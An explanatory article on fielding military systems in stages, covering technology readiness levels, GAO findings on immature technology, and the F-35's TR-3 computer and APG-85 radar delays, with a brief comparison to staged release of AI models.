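# Staged fielding of military equipment and AI models, and the criteria for releasing each capability

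## What it means to field a system in stages

Staged fielding means delivering a system in planned steps, with some of its capabilities left out, switched off or restricted at first. Armed forces use it for aircraft, ships and vehicles whose parts mature at different speeds, and developers of artificial intelligence now do something similar with their models. Fielding itself means physically delivering equipment to the units that will use it. It is separate from release, the formal decision that lets a stated group use a system, or one capability of it, under stated conditions. For example, a unit may have a new radio in its trucks for months before anyone releases the encrypted channel.

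### One vehicle, four choices

Suppose an army has ordered 400 scout vehicles to replace a model from the 1980s. The chassis, engine and armour have had no serious problems in years of trials. The sensor on the mast, which should pick out enemy vehicles at eight kilometres, works in dry weather but fails in heavy rain. The engineers do not know why, and they ask for two more years.

The army can wait for one finished vehicle, train its crews once and never pay to reopen a hull. Meanwhile, crews keep patrolling in the old vehicle, which is easy to overlook because nothing in particular happens on the day a delivery slips. In *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reports that major American weapon programmes now expect to take more than 12 years to deliver a first capability. Long waits also encourage bad designs.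 According to the National Research Council's *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), people are tempted to push immature technology into the current system if the next chance to add it is a decade away, and a single risky part can then hold up the whole programme.

The army can deliver the scout vehicle without the sensor. Crews get the better engine and armour now, and they will plan around the missing sensor because they can see that the mast is empty. The army pays later for a retrofit, which means adding or replacing a part on vehicles that units already have. The cost depends on the original design. According to the National Research Council, staging works only if the first design leaves room for later additions, and major unplanned upgrades often took a great deal of time, redesign and money. The scout vehicle therefore needs a mounting, spare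 electrical power and a data cable for the sensor, even though its designers can only guess the sensor's final weight.

A vehicle can be fielded without a part only if it is worth having without it. Each planned step of a system, with its own set of capabilities, is called an increment. *Program Increments*, a set of teaching slides from the Naval Postgraduate School, says that each increment must be militarily useful and supportable. A scout vehicle with ordinary optics probably meets that standard, but a minesweeper that cannot find mines does not.

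The army could also install the sensor but disable or restrict it. A software lock could keep it off, or a written rule could allow its use in training but forbid crews to fire based on its readings alone. If new software fixes the problem, the army can switch the sensor on without recalling any vehicles, and in the meantime it can collect data from real roads and weather. But if the fix requires new hardware, the army will have to buy 400 replacement sensors. A written rule also works only if crews obey it. A crew under attack has a strong reason to use a sensor that works on most days, even if the rule forbids it, and this would endanger anyone the sensor wrongly marks as an enemy.

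Last, the army can deliver everything and repair the sensor later. In theory, this is the fastest way to field the full vehicle, but it puts the most risk on the crews, who may trust an unreliable reading. It usually involves concurrency, which means producing a system while still developing and testing it. The F-35 fighter is the best-known example. This approach also puts the budget at risk, because the army must repair every vehicle built before engineers find the fault.

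Sometimes a system's faults cannot be fixed. The US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System was meant to give soldiers an augmented-reality headset for close combat. Over eight years and three acquisition efforts, the Army produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions. GAO reports that these do not meet soldiers' needs and will go into storage, though some may be used for testing. The Army lost money and years, but because it did not field the headsets, no soldier depended on a faulty display. An army risks this kind of loss when it buys in quantity before it knows that a system works.

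### Why hold a capability back

So far, the only reason given for holding back the sensor is that it may not work. Weapons policy deals with this reason more than any other, and it is comparatively easy to address because the army can define "working" and test for it in two kinds of trial. A developmental test, usually run with the developer, checks whether the system meets its specification. An operational test checks whether the system does its job when typical users operate it in realistic conditions. A sensor that reaches eight kilometres from a tripod can pass the first test and still fail the second if nobody can read its display in a moving vehicle.

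A sensor may also work but hurt the people who use it. For example, its laser can damage the eyes of infantry standing nearby. Further proof that the sensor finds tanks would not address this risk. The army needs to know at what distance the beam is safe, and it may release the sensor with a rule about where soldiers stand.

An enemy may also exploit a sensor by homing in on its emissions, or by taking one from a wreck and copying it. Good performance then counts against release, because a better sensor is more useful to an enemy who captures it. More testing of the same kind will not settle whether to release the sensor, because the decision now depends on who gets it and what they could do with it. Civilian products raise a similar concern when a criminal could use them against other people.

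The remaining reason for withholding a capability is that nobody can yet tell how it behaves. Suppose the sensor's software learned to recognise vehicles from a million photographs. It does well on every picture the army tries, but no engineer can list the conditions in which it will mistake a bus for a troop carrier. This is worse than knowing that the sensor fails in rain. Another year of testing on the same range would add little. Varied use by different people in different places would help, but the army has not yet allowed it. This is an argument for releasing a little of the capability to some users in order to learn how it behaves.

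The National Research Council's *Achieving Effective Acquisition of Information Technology in the Department of Defense* (2010) distinguishes two reasons for delivering a system in steps, which people often confuse. Weapons programmes do it because some of the technology is immature, and they postpone the parts that depend on it. Information technology programmes often start from mature technology but still deliver in steps, because users cannot describe what they need until they have worked with something real. Microsoft, for instance, released a public test version of Internet Explorer with only 50 to 70 per cent of its functions, so that customers could influence the design while the developers could still change it. The Council wanted information technology programmes to deliver a usable step in under 18 months, whereas the Pentagon's rules suggested under five years for weapons.

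### American policy, 2000 to 2025

Under the older method, "single step to full capability", the US Department of Defense fixed a requirement and then worked towards a first version that met all of it, which usually took more than ten years for a complex weapon. *Evolutionary Acquisition and Spiral Development in DOD Programs* (Pagliano and O'Rourke, 2004), a briefing for Congress, contrasts this with evolutionary acquisition, which replaced it as official policy. Under evolutionary acquisition, the department quickly builds a first version that meets perhaps 50 to 60 per cent of the requirement, then uses experience in the field to shape later versions until one meets all of it. The briefing dates the department's preference for this approach to 2001, while the National Research Council dates it to a revision of the acquisition rules in 2000.

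The 2003 edition of those rules, the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Defense Acquisition System*, describes two ways to field a system in stages. In incremental development, the department knows the end state at the start and reaches it through several increments, each built on technology that is already mature. In spiral development, it knows what capability it wants but works out the final requirements through demonstrations and feedback from users. An army using incremental development for the scout vehicle would set a required sensor range of eight kilometres at the start and schedule a four-kilometre sensor as an earlier increment. Under spiral development, it would specify only that crews need to see further than they do now, field the sensor it had, and decide on the next one after hearing from them.

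Pagliano and O'Rourke describe a dispute over the open end state, which worried the legislators who had to vote the money. Congress would have to approve programmes without a settled design, quantity or total cost, and years later it would have no original benchmark to judge them against. Critics thought Congress could get so far into a programme that it would be hard to withdraw. Defenders replied that the old long-range estimates had only looked complete, and that a reliable account of the next few years was more useful than an unreliable account of twenty. Both points seem partly right, and how much they matter depends on the programme. An open end state leaves little in doubt when the programme is an upgrade to a tank already in service, as Pagliano and O'Rourke note, but for a new national missile defence it leaves open what the country is buying.

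Congress had already required by law that a spiral programme have a plan approved at a high level, with test plans and measurable exit criteria, and that no phase go on to acquisition until it had met them. The department's policy added an independent operational assessment before each increment was released to users. Yet GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003) found that the policy lacked firm controls. For example, it had no measure of when a design was stable enough to go forward, whereas leading companies wanted 90 per cent of the engineering drawings first. Officials could therefore judge large unknowns to be acceptable risks and carry on. The department agreed only in part, and believed that its existing controls were enough.

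The terminology also caused confusion. In a draft report to Congress, the department counted no approved spiral development programmes as of the end of September 2003. Half a year later, Pagliano and O'Rourke listed a destroyer, an airborne laser and several other programmes as using "evolutionary acquisition with spiral development". By 2006 the National Research Council had concluded that inconsistent use of these terms was obscuring the policy's purpose.

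The policy may have had little effect. More than twenty years after the department first said it preferred staged delivery, GAO still found slow, linear development in the most expensive programmes, and acquisition policy still did not make iterative development a founding principle for all of them. GAO blamed this partly on incentives. Officials have to secure long-term funding before they know what the military needs, and they have reason to commit money quickly so they don't lose it to another programme.

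On 7 November 2025, Pete Hegseth, head of what is now called the Department of War, announced the most recent attempt to reform the whole acquisition system. The Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform* lists three memorandums, on acquisition, requirements and arms transfers, and a strategy. According to Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process*, a law firm's summary, Hegseth offered in his speech to buy "the 85% solution" and improve it over time. He said this would "increase acquisition risk to decrease operational risk". The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* gives priority to equipment that meets needs faster, even when it does not meet every requirement. It also returns oversight of testing for most programmes from a central office to the individual services.

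The memorandum on acquisition bears most directly on increments. *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026), a briefing from the Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation, describes its terms. Each increment should have a target date for first fielding, a unit cost goal and a minimum standard for mission effectiveness. Every other attribute can be traded off throughout development. The signed text may differ in detail, because Breaking Defense (2025) printed much the same wording from a draft, and Hastings cites the memorandum under a shorter title than the one the department announced.

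This reverses the 2003 rule, under which the maturity of the technology was to determine a programme's path, and so its date, unless some other factor was overriding. Now the date comes first, and the contents of the increment change to fit it. Software developers call this time-boxing. Work may slip to the next round, but the round ends on schedule. Under either rule, the army could send out its scout vehicles with an empty mast. The rules differ when a sensor is nearly ready on the day of delivery, because the 2003 rule favours leaving it off and the new one gives managers a reason to leave it on.

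Hegseth's bargain is sound when crews can do without the missing 15 per cent, because a late vehicle endangers them and a less capable one mostly does not. It is much weaker when the fault is in something they rely on. An unreliable sensor in service is an operational risk, however the programme office described it. The minimum standard of effectiveness is the protection against this, and much depends on who sets it and who checks it. The incentives favour speed. By Hastings's account, the main measure on the new scorecards is the time from an agreed need to first and full capability, while the share of equipment fit for use is one of the secondary measures. Managers' extra pay will also depend partly on delivery time. As of June 2026, GAO had noted the plans but had not yet judged their results.

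### Staged release of an AI model

For an AI model, staged release means starting with few users or strong restrictions and widening access as evidence accumulates. A developer might begin with a small group of outside testers and end with the general public, with several tiers in between. The reasons for holding back are the ones above, but whether the model works is often a smaller concern. Developers hold abilities back because criminals could exploit them, or because tests can't predict how the model will behave once millions of people use it.

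A manufacturer can leave the radar out of an aircraft, but an AI model has no separate part that holds the ability to break into computers. Its abilities come from a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. Much of what lets a model find a flaw in a program for an owner who wants to repair it also lets it find the flaw for a thief. The developer can leave out some of the equipment around the model, such as a web browser or a tool for running code. It mostly restricts the abilities in the weights rather than removing them, by training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering what goes in and comes out, and checking who holds an account. Anyone who gets past these restrictions can use the abilities, as if every scout vehicle had the sensor on its mast behind a software lock.

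## Judging whether a component is mature enough

An army can't decide whether to wait for the scout vehicle's sensor unless it knows how far the sensor is from working. A contractor may call a part "nearly ready" whether it needs two more months or six more years. Armed forces therefore use the technology readiness level (TRL), a score from 1 to 9 based on what engineers have demonstrated. NASA devised the scale, and the Air Force Research Laboratory adapted it for weapons.

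### The nine levels

GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) defines each level and illustrates the scale with an aircraft radio. The table applies the same definitions to the scout vehicle's sensor.

| Level | Evidence needed | The sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Researchers have observed the basic principle | Papers show that vehicles give off heat that a detector could pick up |
| 2 | Someone has proposed a use, still without proof | Engineers sketch a heat sensor for a mast |
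| 3 | Analysis and laboratory tests support the separate elements | A detector on a bench registers a warm engine |
| 4 | Rough versions of the parts work together in a laboratory | Detector, lens and processor, wired together by hand, produce an image |
| 5 | Better versions work together in a simulated environment | The assembly finds targets in a chamber with artificial heat and dust |
| 6 | A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment, such as a realistic laboratory | A complete model finds targets while a rig shakes it like a moving vehicle |
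| 7 | A prototype close to the final design works in an operational environment | The sensor finds vehicles across open country from a borrowed truck |
| 8 | The final version works under expected conditions | The sensor meets its specification on the scout vehicle, using the vehicle's own power and display |
| 9 | The final version works under mission conditions | Ordinary crews use it successfully on patrol or in an operational test |

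As the score rises, the test article more closely resembles the finished product, and the test site more closely resembles the field. The score does not reflect how many times the sensor worked, so a sensor that succeeded on one afternoon could get the same score as one that succeeded on fifty.

The scale also leaves room for argument. The sensor in the earlier example works in dry weather but fails in heavy rain. Its dry-weather trials might justify level 7, but it can't reach level 8, because an army should expect rain. A programme office that wanted to proceed could report a 7 without lying, and someone reading only the number would not learn that the sensor fails in heavy rain.

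### Level 6 or level 7

American policy has been that a technology should reach level 6 before system development, the stage at which the Department of Defense commits to designing a particular weapon. Congress reinforced this in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2006. According to GAO that year, the act called for the official who approves the start of development to certify that the programme meets certain requirements, including technology maturity. GAO itself wants level 7. Most of the leading companies in its 1999 study wanted level 8, except for space technology, which they accepted at level 6 because it is so hard to test in orbit.

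GAO argues for the higher level because problems cost less to fix before the commitment than after it. When a test fails in a laboratory, a small team tries something else, but if the same test fails during product development, a large engineering workforce may have to wait for that team. Industry experts told GAO that solving a problem before product development brings a tenfold saving. That figure is an estimate, but the reasoning seems sound.

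Replying to GAO in 1999, the department agreed that technology should reach level 7 before managers put it into a weapon, but added that the urgency of a threat and the lifetime cost of a system also mattered. But at the time, a technology that needed $100 million to mature often had to join a weapon programme to get the money. The department's science and technology organisations had about $8 billion a year for several thousand projects, while a single weapon programme could receive more than $1 billion.

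This happened with the Airborne Laser, a weapon carried in an aircraft. In 1992 the Air Force planned to bring the laser and its beam control to level 6 or 7 as a research project. Four years later, worried about funding and support, it turned the project into a weapon programme while the two technologies were only at levels 3 and 4. The programme got its funding, but it had to meet all the users' requirements while the basic technology was still unproven.

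Officials have also treated immaturity as a risk they can manage. In 2006 an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense told GAO that the office generally accepted immature technologies at the start of a programme if there was a plan to mature them by its design review. Such a plan has some value, but it is a forecast, and the scale exists so that officials don't have to rely on forecasts.

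### GAO's evidence from 1999 to 2026

The 1999 study covered 23 technologies, 19 from five weapon programmes and four from Ford and the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the manager of each technology to score how mature it had been when it entered the product's design, then compared the scores with later costs and delays. Programmes that began with their key technologies at levels 6 to 8 were meeting their targets, while those that accepted level 5 or lower had large overruns. The Army's BAT submunition, which was to find tanks partly by their sound, began with technologies at levels 2 and 3. Its development cost grew by 88 per cent and its schedule by 62 per cent. The Comanche helicopter began with technologies at levels 3 and 5. Its cost grew by 101 per cent and its schedule by 120 per cent, though GAO noted that funding cuts and changes of scope contributed.

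By 1985, Hughes's laboratory had ground-tested a new solar cell, which was enough for level 6. On that score alone, the cell could have gone ahead. Hughes's managers held it back because they doubted that the available materials, reactors and test equipment could support production, a concern the scale barely covers. They kept the cell in research, tried it on a version of an existing satellite, and only then began developing the HS-702 satellite around it. The wait lasted about ten years, and the HS-702 had no cost growth or delay.

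The 23 technologies provide limited evidence. GAO could report costs and delays for only four products, since three of the weapon programmes were too young, and ten of the technologies belonged to BAT and the Comanche. GAO had also chosen the companies for their success, and voice controls for a Jaguar are much easier to develop than a new military helicopter. The comparison within the Comanche is more persuasive because its technologies shared the same programme and budget problems. The rotor and engine, at level 5, caused less trouble than the infrared sensor and avionics, which started at level 3.

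By 2006 the department had adopted much of GAO's advice as policy, and GAO reviewed 23 programmes to see whether officials followed it. All had won approval to start development between October 2000 and December 2004. Nearly 80 per cent did not fully follow the knowledge-based process. They had skipped the earlier review at which officials should have compared what the military wanted with the available technology, money and time. GAO had maturity data for 18 programmes, and 13 of those began development with at least one critical technology below the department's own standard.

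This is good evidence that officials bypassed the policy, but weaker evidence of the consequences. In ten of the 23 programmes, development costs were already expected to grow by more than 30 per cent or the first delivery to slip by at least a year. But the Navy's Multi-Mission Maritime Aircraft, which had started with none of its critical technologies mature, had no reported growth in cost or schedule as of December 2005. That programme was still fairly new, so any problems may not have appeared yet.

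GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) examines the middle tier of acquisition, a rapid route on which programmes should prototype or field a system within five years. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered it with immature technologies, some at level 3 or 4. In seven of the eight current programmes that GAO compared, the technologies were still immature. Carson's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), a conference paper summarising GAO's 2025 edition, also reports limited progress among rapid programmes that had begun with immature technologies.

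GAO counts anything at level 6 or lower as immature, except for satellites, so a programme could meet the department's usual standard and still be among the 18. That probably doesn't explain most of the result, because GAO says the programmes it reviewed generally started at around level 5 or lower. The count may be too low, because eleven programmes since 2018 started without identifying any critical technologies, so there was nothing to score. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme identified its critical technologies only this year, seven years after the Army put it on the rapid route, and several were immature.

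According to GAO, department policy says the route is not for programmes that focus mainly on developing technology, but it sets no minimum level of maturity, so programmes can start with immature technologies. GAO recommended that programmes either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department agreed.

GAO's example of success is the F-15EX fighter, which started with critical technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. But it is a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, so it had other advantages. Replacing the B-52 bomber's engines will take 14 years from the start of the programme's rapid phase to a first usable capability. The new engines are commercial, and I would guess that much of the difficulty lies in fitting them to an old aircraft.

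### Minimum viable products and off-ramps

GAO's remedy is to make the first delivery smaller. The companies it studied begin with a minimum viable product, a version with just enough capability for customers to find it valuable. GAO reports that the companies review the business case for each product at least every six months and save their largest investments until they have validated this first design. If a technology falls behind, they take an "off-ramp" by removing it from the first version, developing it separately, and adding it to a later version once it is ready.

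The Navy did this in the 1990s with the Virginia-class submarine. It wanted a new rubber-based system for ejecting torpedoes because it needed something quiet, light and cheap, but the technology failed its endurance tests. According to GAO, the Navy accepted small increases in weight and cost and used the proven system from the older Seawolf submarine. This did not delay the first boat, and the Navy planned to install the new system on the fourth.

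The Army refused a similar compromise on the Comanche. The programme's manager doubted that the infrared sensor and avionics would be ready in time, and asked to relax the requirements. The officials in charge of requirements thought he was too cautious and insisted on the original ones. They also rejected a more mature infrared sensor that might have performed well enough, because it was heavier. About ten years after the programme began, neither the sensor they had chosen nor the avionics had passed level 5.

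An off-ramp requires an alternative to the immature component. The Navy had an older ejection system that worked, but the Army had no other way to do BAT's job, and BAT was useless if it couldn't find tanks. Without an alternative, a programme must either wait or accept the risk. Most programmes have not prepared even for the easier cases, where an alternative exists. In 2026 only 16 of the 48 programmes that GAO assessed had or planned a minimum viable product that fully met GAO's definition. Of 23 selected programmes on the rapid route, 14 did not intend to develop one.

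### How far to trust a readiness score

A component can score well on maturity and still belong to a programme that runs far over cost and schedule. In 1999 GAO praised the Marine Corps for delaying a new amphibious vehicle from 1991 to 1995 while its engine matured. The engine reached level 6 by the programme's launch and level 7 by early 1999, when the programme was within 15 per cent of its cost and schedule estimates. By GAO's 2006 report, the vehicle had been renamed the Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, its development cost had grown by 61 per cent and its schedule by 70 per cent. These figures don't show what caused the growth.

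Levels 8 and 9 do test a part inside the complete system, but officials commit at level 6 or 7, before they have that evidence. Some engineers therefore use a companion scale, the integration readiness level, which scores the connection between two parts. It focuses on the right problem but adds a lot of work, because ten parts can have up to 45 connections. It also depends on judgement, as the original scale does. A more direct test is to build a prototype with all the critical technologies and let users try it in realistic conditions. GAO found that leading companies do this before they finalise a design.

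Self-scoring is another weakness. The managers in the 1999 study scored their own technologies, often years later, when they knew which ones had caused trouble. Managers also have a reason to score generously when a low score could delay their programme's funding. The Army rated the Comanche's infrared sensor and avionics as a moderate risk, although they were only at level 3.

Independent assessors can help with this. On BAT, the contractor replaced a proven navigation unit with a newer type, and the programme's manager asked an Army research centre to assess the new unit. GAO reports that the centre found it too immature and recommended an existing one, which the programme eventually used. But an honest score only helps if someone acts on it. The Pentagon office responsible for checking programmes' assessments accepted plans in place of mature technology.

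Software fits the scale badly because it keeps changing. A new version of the sensor's software could fix its problem with rain but introduce a fault in fog, so the old score would no longer apply. Testers could tie each score to a specific version and repeat the relevant trials after each major change. Even then, working code may not suit its users. The Space Force cancelled OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, in April 2026 after more than 13 years and $7 billion. GAO had found in 2019 that the programme was not incorporating users' feedback and that unresolved problems were accumulating. Scoring the readiness of each piece of software would probably not have revealed these failings.

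GAO's comparisons are also observational. Programmes that start with immature parts are often attempting something harder, so some of them would have run late anyway. The repeated pattern across decades and the comparison within the Comanche programme make GAO's advice more credible, but neither is enough to estimate how much delay a higher standard would prevent.

GAO generally measures delay from the start of a programme, which leaves out any years spent maturing a technology beforehand. Suppose one programme waits four years and then takes the ten it promised, while another starts at once, promises ten and takes thirteen. The first records no delay and the second records three years, but the second delivers a year earlier. GAO acknowledged in 1999 that its recommended practices may not make technology mature any faster. Waiting for a technology to mature in a laboratory is still much cheaper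 than waiting with a full workforce, and it makes the delivery date easier to predict. But soldiers may not get the equipment any sooner unless the army can field a useful version without the late part.

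## Delivering the platform before a part is ready

An army that fields a vehicle now and adds a part later has to leave room for that part in the first design. The designers may not know how much heat it will give off, or even which part will be late.

### What the first version must provide

The scout vehicle's mast needs room for the sensor and for the mechanic who will fit it, possibly in a tent in winter. The frame must be able to carry the sensor's weight, and the vehicle must handle properly before the sensor is installed. The missing weight hardly matters on a truck, but an aircraft with an empty nose needs ballast to fly safely.

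A sensor that needs more power also needs more cooling, because almost all the electricity that electronics use turns into heat. If the designers provide only as much power and cooling as the latest estimate, any growth in the sensor's needs could mean reopening 400 hulls to fit a bigger generator and radiator. Spare capacity also costs money, and every vehicle carries it, including any that never get the sensor.

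The vehicle and the sensor need a stable interface, meaning the bolts, plugs and data formats that connect them, so that two teams can work separately for years. If the sensor team changes the connector after the army has received 200 vehicles, all 200 will have the wrong one.

The army also wants a fallback, an existing part that fits the same mounting. Crews can use ordinary optics on the mast while they wait for the new sensor, though they lose some range. A fallback is easy to lose by accident, because a mounting designed around the new sensor may no longer accept the old one.

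Building a system from separate modules helps less than one might expect because the modules depend on one another, as Dillard and Ford (2007) point out in *From Amorphous to Defined*, a study for the Naval Postgraduate School. For example, a better radar may need more cooling, which may require a stronger engine. The F-35 fighter has had almost all of these problems.

### New computers for the F-35

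Lockheed Martin builds the F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter, in three versions: the F-35A for the Air Force, the F-35B, which can land vertically, for the Marine Corps, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. The programme is trying to add a package of upgrades called Block 4, which includes new weapons, a better radar and electronic warfare equipment. According to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), the programme planned in 2018 to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026. Many of them need Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion set of new processors, memory and cockpit displays.

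The first goal for TR-3 was only to make the new computers do what the old ones, known as TR-2, already did. Even this proved difficult. The main processor's design was immature, so the supplier had quality problems, delivered late, and produced too few units. Test pilots found that the software did not start reliably, and the radar and cockpit displays also had problems.

The US services would not take jets in this state, so deliveries stopped for a year while Lockheed kept building fighters and parking them at its own sites. More than 100 aircraft could have ended up there, which worried the programme office partly because damage at one site might affect so many of them.

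In July 2024 the programme began accepting the jets with cut-down software. According to *F-35 Lightning II*, a review of fiscal 2025 by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the programme disabled some combat functions to make the new computers more stable. Older F-35s already had these functions, so the newest jets arrived less capable than the ones they were joining. The services used the new jets for training.

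General James Hecker, who commanded US air forces in Europe, warned that month that the TR-3 problems were not over (Losey, *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects*, 2024). By September the United States had accepted 36 of the jets (Losey, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*, 2024).

Switching functions off got the jets out of storage and let pilots fly them, but it also moved much of the risk from Lockheed to the government. GAO reports that the programme withheld about $5 million per jet, to be released in portions as Lockheed met criteria such as proving that the weapons worked. The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes biggest-ever F-35 deal* puts the price of an F-35 at about $100 million. On those figures, the government withheld only about 5 per cent of the price of a jet that could not be used in combat.

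DOT&E counted 158 deliveries of jets with the new computers by the end of September 2025, and none of the jets delivered to the US services was capable of combat. By May, GAO had already counted 174 jets that were not capable of combat. The totals differ, perhaps because the two offices counted deliveries to different customers.

The programme planned to start loading limited combat software in July 2025, and Lockheed expected to deliver combat-capable jets in 2026, three years late. But Breaking Defense's *US poised to accept new F-35s without radars, sources say* reported in March 2026 that it was still unclear when the Pentagon would certify the software for combat. The F-35s then operating in places like Iran were older jets with the old computers. In October, the Straits Times still listed TR-3 delays among the programme's main problems.

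These delays have probably reduced the fleet's readiness. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 25 per cent in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials blamed the drop in 2025 partly on new jets that lacked working software, and also on corrosion and scarce spare parts, according to Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

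### The effect on older jets

One might expect the trouble with TR-3 to leave the older jets alone, since they still had computers that worked. They were due to receive one last software version, 30R08. DOT&E compares it with the two versions before it:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
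| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | None by the end of September 2025 |
| All planned capabilities included | Yes | No | No |

The programme released 30R07 in the planned month, but without some of what it had promised. It then missed the date for 30R08 by more than two years and still had to drop some of the planned contents. Developers first flew 30R08 in December 2021, and it was still unfinished more than 45 months later. Each of the two earlier versions had taken 13 months from first flight to release.

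In February 2024 the operational testers stopped testing 30R08 because of severe faults and general instability. They resumed limited testing that October but did not begin the full trials until September 2025. During fiscal 2025 they filed 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most serious category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E takes this as a sign of inadequate regression testing, which means repeating old tests after each change to check that nothing has broken.

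DOT&E says the upgrade to the new TR-3 computers created extra development and testing work, which contributed to the delay in software for the older jets. Most of the developers' test aircraft had also switched to TR-3, so the operational testers had to help by flying unfinished versions of 30R08. A late part can therefore delay vehicles that were never going to carry it, if both versions need the same engineers and test equipment.

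Lieutenant General Gregory Masiello, who runs the F-35 programme, gives a more positive account. He told senators in June 2026 that 22 of 55 Block 4 upgrades had reached the fleet, seven of them in the previous year (Wolfe, 2026, *Six F-35Bs Delivered Without Radars Thus Far, Program Director Says*). DOT&E says that the programme fielded no new combat capability in fiscal 2025. Both statements could be true if the seven recent upgrades arrived after September 2025 or did not add to combat capability, but the number of upgrades alone shows little about what a pilot can now do.

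### Fighters without radars

The F-35's current radar, the APG-81, works, but its maker, Northrop Grumman, is developing a more powerful replacement called the APG-85. The two radars are different sizes, so jets built for the new one have a different bulkhead, the structure in the nose that holds the radar, and the old radar does not fit in them. The Pentagon planned to introduce the APG-85 with Lot 17, a production batch whose deliveries began in 2025, but the new bulkheads were ready before the radars.

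For months it was unclear who had received jets without radars. Early in 2026 the trade publication Defense Daily cited an anonymous source who said every F-35 delivered to the US services since June 2025, including the Air Force's, had lacked one. The Air Force denied this and said its Lot 17 jets were arriving with the old radar, according to TWZ's *Air Force Now Denies Receiving F-35s Without Radars*.

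Breaking Defense's sources gave an explanation consistent with the denial: the Marine Corps had ordered the new bulkhead for Lot 17, while the Air Force and Navy would not switch until Lot 18. On 23 June, Masiello confirmed to senators that the Marines had accepted six jets without radars. TWZ's *It's Official*, published that week, reported no confirmation of similar deliveries to the other two services.

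The true number of incomplete jets may be higher. Defense Daily's *At Least 15 F-35s "DD-250'ed" Since May 2025* cites a list from the Pentagon's contract management agency showing that at least 15 recently built F-35s lacked required equipment, though not necessarily a radar.

A jet with ballast in its nose can still fly and receive radar data from another F-35 over a data link. TWZ points out that it must stay within reach of that aircraft, and that it loses much of its ability to jam an enemy electronically because the radar does some of the jamming. Breaking Defense's sources expected the services to keep such jets for training. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told it that pilots could learn to fly in them, but that this training would be less relevant to the most demanding missions.

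According to TWZ, budget documents show the first production radars coming no earlier than April 2028 and costing nearly $9 million each. In March, Breaking Defense's sources had thought the radar might be ready in 2027, but they warned that more than 100 jets could arrive without one if the delays continued.

The programme is now designing a bulkhead that takes either radar. It probably won't be ready until Lot 20, whose deliveries should begin around 2028, so this fallback may arrive at about the same time as the new radar. Foreign customers avoid the problem for now because the United States has not cleared the new radar for export. They will probably keep receiving jets with the old radar and a bulkhead that fits it.

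The radar is itself in production while still being developed. Defense Daily's *APG-85 Radar in LRIP, Northrop Grumman Says; F-35 Program Declines Comment* reports that Northrop had started low-rate production and had only recently entered integration and testing. In September 2026 the company received nearly $124 million for parts that take a long time to make, for 67 more radars, according to Defense Daily's *Northrop Grumman Receives Long-Lead Funding for 67 APG-85 Radars for F-35s*. The Pentagon expects that work to finish in February 2031.

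Even a jet with the right bulkhead and a finished radar will have very little spare cooling. Masiello told senators that the complete Block 4 package would use all 32 kilowatts available, and that leaving no margin was "not a smart way to go". The programme wants 62 to 80 kilowatts in future, and Wolfe reports that the new radar and Block 4 need this much to work fully. But in TWZ's account, Masiello said the radar could go into the jet without the larger cooling upgrade, which is mainly for capabilities after Block 4. He declined to discuss in public how the missing margin would affect the radar's first years in service.

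The programme has known about the shortfall since 2008. According to GAO, the engine already runs harder than it was designed to so that it can supply power and cooling, and officials estimate that the extra wear has added $38 billion to the programme's lifetime cost. That is more than twice the $16.5 billion the department estimated for Block 4 in 2021. Providing more capacity at the start would also have cost money, but it is very unlikely to have cost $38 billion.

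Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine, is developing an upgrade. In September 2026 the company announced that the design had passed a review, and described the upgrade as a drop-in replacement for new and existing jets (Pratt & Whitney, 2026). Masiello expects it to enter service in 2031, with only a marginal increase in cooling. A full replacement for the cooling system should follow a few years later. The programme has already postponed some Block 4 capabilities because they need the upgraded engine.

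### Whether building early saves time

The programme says it chose this approach deliberately. A Marine Corps spokesperson told TWZ and Breaking Defense that officials had understood the risk of having aircraft ready before their new parts. The spokesperson said the alternative was to keep building the previous version, Block 3, and later open up every jet for an extensive retrofit. Building jets that could accept the new parts saved "multiple years of retrofit hardware installation".

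This argument is reasonable in principle. Installing a bulkhead on the production line costs less than cutting one out of a finished aircraft, and a squadron can't use a jet while it is in a depot. If the new parts had been only a few months late, the decision would probably look sensible now.

GAO reports that the F-35's TR-3 upgrade is three years behind schedule and that the programme will finish even a reduced Block 4 no earlier than 2031, five years late. In 2024 Lockheed delivered 110 F-35s, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. TR-3 was the main cause, though parts shortages also contributed.

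The defence also leaves out what happens while a jet waits. If Lockheed had delivered a fighter in July 2024 with the old computers and radar, the services could have prepared it for combat straight away and used it until a depot had room to convert it. The fighter it actually delivered that month was probably still confined to training 20 months later. For that jet, building early saves time only if the conversion would have kept it out of service for longer than the wait. The spokesperson's "multiple years" seems to refer to work across the whole fleet, not the time any one jet would spend in a depot.

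In the programme's favour, training jets free older ones for other work, and under the alternative the government would have had to buy the old computers and then replace them. Suppliers may also have been winding down production of the old parts. A proper comparison would require knowing how long each conversion takes and what it costs, but the programme's public defence includes neither figure.

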